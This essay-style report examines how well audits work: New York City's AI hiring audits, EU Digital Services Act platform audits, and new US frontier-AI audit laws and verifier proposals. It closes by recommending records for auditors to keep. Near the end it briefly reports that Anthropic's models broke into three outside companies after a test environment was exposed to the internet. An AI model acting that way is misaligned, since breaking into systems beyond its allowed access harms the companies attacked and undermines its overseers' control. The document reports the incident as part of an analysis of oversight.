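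Employers also have a reason to keep quiet. A low ratio could help an applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost far more than the theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year. This may be why the published results look so good. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that 96 per cent of the 386 ratios in the reports Wright's team collected were above 0.8.

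A good ratio can be misleading because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose that in the example above another 50 applicants didn't state their sex and the tool rejected them all. If all 50 were women, only 40 of 150 women got through, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios for many of the audited tools could fall below 0.8 after allowing for missing data.

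Researchers tried to collect every audit published up to November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central archive. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the previous year's results. Checking whether a tool has become fairer requires both years' results, and often means relying on copies that researchers happened to save.

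In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law, summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department's low count of violations was therefore due more to its own checking than to employers' compliance.

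Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. That 77 per cent acceptance rate doesn't show what the department turned down. It would not study why it received so few complaints, look for violations that nobody had complained about, or fully investigate the ones the comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That reasoning is circular, because applicants rarely know enough about an employer's software to complain, and the department won't look for violations without a complaint.

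### Three rounds of platform audits in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced a much better record. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow the Act. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and recommends fixes. The company then publishes a report in which it lists what it will fix and explains why it refuses any recommendation.

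KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that negative opinions fell from 11 to 6 per cent between the first two rounds of audits, while positive ones rose from 72 to 79 per cent. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in showing that audits work, though anyone can check its figures against the public reports. The rounds are also harder to compare because the second included four services that the first did not. The figures must also leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, because the three kinds of opinion add up to 100 per cent in each year. If auditors decline to judge the most contentious obligations, the share of negative opinions can fall without any platform improving.

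The share of negative opinions on the rules for recommender systems, which choose what users see, fell from between 13 and 25 per cent in the first round of audits to zero in the second. But the share rose from 15 to 43 per cent for the duty to tell people what a platform decided about content they had reported and how to challenge the decision. KPMG also found little evidence that platforms' quick fixes to content moderation would last.

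Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) is an example of a good record of fixes. Google's auditor, EY, examined 352 obligations across five services and made 21 negative findings. The report states that Google has fixed 18 of them. EY had already checked 11 of those fixes, including nine for problems that dated back to the first audit. The other seven won't be independently checked until the next audit. The nine checked fixes to older problems are probably the clearest evidence that these audits changed conduct, though Google also faced possible fines from the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act.

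Not all the faults were serious. One negative finding was for a missing summary of a single policy on product ratings. Under the Act's rules, one negative finding makes the opinion on the whole service negative, so 19 of the 23 services that KPMG reviewed failed overall in the second round. The overall result doesn't show whether a service failed because of a missing summary or because it didn't protect children.

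X, formerly Twitter, shows how a company can improve its audit results without fixing the problems. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to issue negative opinions on how a platform assesses and reduces risks to society, such as threats to public health or elections. For example, X claimed to have assessed the risks of how it used data but couldn't produce the assessment. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these risks, partly because the European Commission was investigating the same matters and might disagree with FTI. X then hired a different auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. KPMG's analysis of the second round of audits lists no negative opinions for X.

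Some European rules require companies to change auditors, so a switch isn't proof of bad faith. Of the original 19 services, only X and the Chinese marketplace AliExpress switched after the first round. KPMG audited AliExpress in that round, but by 2026 its auditor was FTI, the firm X had dropped. FTI was no gentler with AliExpress, finding that it "has not demonstrated that its mitigation measures were sufficiently effective" against illegal and unsafe products.

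That finding comes from the third round, which *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described on 1 December. In that round, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running because the site still refuses to check every visitor's age, a clear case of an audit that changed nothing. Elsewhere, auditors kept declining to judge matters that regulators were investigating. KPMG gave no opinion on TikTok's protections for minors, and Deloitte left out seven risks at the clothing marketplace Shein. The auditors argue that regulators hold evidence auditors can't see. Albert suspects that the auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. As a result, the public gets no audit opinion on the matters that worry regulators most.

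Comparing one year with another has also become harder. Meta merged its risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram, cut their length by 45 per cent and changed how it ranks risks. Scott and Jahangir found that TikTok, Bing, Pornhub, XVideos and Shein had changed their measures too. According to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026), the Commission opened an evaluation of the whole Act on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish by November 2027.

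### What the new AI laws require

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the law firm Cooley, they must publish a safety framework that defines thresholds for catastrophic risk and sets out safeguards, protection for unreleased model weights and the use of outside evaluators. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

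From 2028, each of these developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assesses its internal controls, identifies any material deviations and can recommend improvements. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

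Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is only 0.6 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered, so the fines alone are unlikely to deter anyone. Much will depend on whether customers, investors and the attorney general act on the published reports.

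New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In Illinois, several technology trade groups argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors or settled standards. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill.

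California has started by setting rules for auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom approved two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that assess the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Companies can pay the verifiers that assess them, but the payment can't depend on the result. No company has to hire a verifier, and the office of the law's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary.

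AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors can offer the audits the law covers, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. Legislators relaxed one safeguard, according to the summaries of successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. An auditor who hopes for a job offer the month after the audit has much the same motive to be lenient as the credit analysts who rated their future employers generously.

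In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require outside audits of leading AI developers. It would also override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on frontier AI audits, transparency or incident reporting, so it could displace Illinois's audits before the first one takes place. MLex (2026) reported that the bill had not advanced by 10 September, and Representative Ted Lieu was still calling for a committee vote later that month.

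In the White House accord, leading AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary, so a company could choose a lenient one or stop using one without breaking the law. The government also runs a separate voluntary assessment scheme, which President Trump promised in an executive order in June. According to MLex, the government has kept the details private, so outsiders can't judge whether a company has met the scheme's terms.

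### Passing an audit by writing weak rules

The main objection to the Illinois law is that a developer writes much of the standard it has to meet. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains, the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, and does not judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

If an audit checks only whether a company kept its own promises, the company with the more dangerous model can get the better public report. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model if more than 5 per cent of attempts to get past its safeguards succeed. It releases a model at 8 per cent, and the auditor reports a deviation. Another developer promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards". Its staff hold a meeting to consider them, the company releases a model at 40 per cent, and the auditor reports no deviation.

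AI companies' frameworks contain promises that no auditor could find a company to have broken. NYU Stern quotes one that reads "we may also solicit external expert input". Companies have been weakening their frameworks even without audits, and an audit gives them another reason to do it.

The older laws suggest that this would happen. New York employers decide whether Local Law 144 covers them, and most of those in the study published no audit. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is so broad on some points that platforms supply the detail. In its report, for instance, Google promises to translate Google Maps' terms of service in line with its own "operational benchmark". DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors for failing to set proper criteria and doing limited testing. The Gujarat experiment is also less encouraging than it looks, because the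 state set the pollution limits and factories could not change them.

The Illinois audits still have some value despite the objection. The law specifies what a framework must contain, so a developer can set its thresholds too high but can't leave them out. An auditor can also check facts that outsiders can't see. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor could have examined the tests OpenAI cited and reported whether staff had settled on their reading of the policy before the release or after The Midas Project complained. Audits would most restrain companies that have made precise promises, so a reader should judge the framework before giving any credit for a clean report.

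### Licensed verifiers

Supporters of independent verification answer the objection by proposing that somebody other than the company decide what is safe enough. Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a version of this in 2023. The government would set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators to achieve them, and require developers to hire one of these regulators. The regulator could penalise its clients, and could lose its licence if it failed to achieve the outcomes. The appeal is that private bodies can hire technical staff and update their methods faster than a government department, while elected officials still decide how much risk is acceptable.

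Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would judge whether a company's framework actually keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds, so a vague framework could fail. They also expect that requiring verification by law would create a profession, with engineers and insurers building expertise outside the AI companies. Both writers are defending their own idea, and Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification.

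Keller Scholl, whose account of the rating agencies appeared earlier, thinks competition between verifiers would ruin the scheme. He expects developers to choose the quickest and cheapest verifier, so verifiers will compete to offer the minimum the government allows. Customers won't necessarily object, because much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who never bought it. Someone who buys a building, by contrast, wants strict fire safety because they could lose the building. Scholl also doubts that punishment would come soon enough or be severe enough. The accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for example, paid a fine of only $745,000. He points out that Fathom's version, which would be voluntary for developers, lacks the penalties that Hadfield and Clark wanted private regulators to impose.

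Another weakness of threatening to withdraw licences is that disasters are rare. Suppose that the clients of a careless verifier have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those of a careful one 0.5 per cent. Over five years, the careless verifier would have a 90 per cent chance of a clean record and the careful one 98 per cent. A government that relied on outcomes would learn almost nothing about which licence to withdraw until a catastrophe had happened.

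Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers shopping for a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. I think he overstates the dilemma, because Gujarat assigned its pollution auditors at random and still rewarded those with the most accurate readings. The harder problem is that no instrument measures the risk of catastrophe, whereas somebody could check an auditor's reading by measuring a factory's pollution again. Accuracy bonuses could work for narrower questions, such as how often a safeguard fails.

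Separating who pays auditors from who chooses them would help in any case. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators tell her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". A legal right of access would solve that problem, but pooled payment wouldn't, because the company would still control access.

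Requiring audits by law also has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the station that organisations assessed only because the law demands it tend to do the minimum, which makes deeper changes harder to achieve. If he is right, mandatory audits could make some currently cooperative companies less open.

### Records to start keeping now

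The Illinois law will cover nearly all the leading developers, so few unaudited companies will be left for comparison. Researchers will have to compare each company with its own past, which works only if someone keeps the right records.

| Record | What to keep | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct before the law | Measurements from 2026 and 2027, such as how much internal AI activity a developer monitors | New York's audits began with the law, so they can't show whether hiring became fairer |
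| Findings by severity | Every finding, with a grade that the auditor sets before the developer replies | In Europe a missing summary can fail a whole service |
| Fixes verified at the next audit | Whether the next auditor confirmed each fix, found the fault again, or learned that the company had refused | Seven of Google's 18 fixes rested on its own word |
| Changes to the rules audited | The old and new frameworks, and whether the developer would have passed under each | Platforms changed their risk measures, and readers lost the comparison |
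| Auditors replaced | Who left, what they had found, and who chose the successor | X's opinions improved after it changed auditors |
| Incidents | When each one happened, when someone discovered it, and who did | Outsiders learn mostly what companies choose to disclose |

Evidence of how companies behaved before the law is the most urgent to collect, because nobody can gather it later. Companies will probably prepare for the first audit during 2027, so a baseline from December 2027 would already include any improvements they made in anticipation. The evaluators now at OpenAI and Anthropic could supply an earlier baseline if the companies let them publish enough detail.

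The record of rule changes would partly address the objection about weak rules. If the auditor also reported whether a company would have passed under last year's framework, one that passed only by loosening its commitments would have to explain why it no longer met the old ones. This would not expose a framework that was weak from the start, which readers can judge only by comparing it with other companies' frameworks.

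Each report also needs a permanent public copy. Illinois could post every audit in one place and leave the old ones up. This would cost very little and save researchers from spending hundreds of hours searching, as Gerchick's team did.

Incidents are the closest of the six records to actual harm, but a simple count could mislead. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records. According to Freedman and Hadfield, it found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, without anyone noticing, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. A good audit regime would make companies search like this more often, so reported incidents might well rise in its first years. The delay between an incident and its discovery is a better early sign. If auditors are improving how companies monitor their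 models, that delay should shrink from months to days, even as the number of reports rises.
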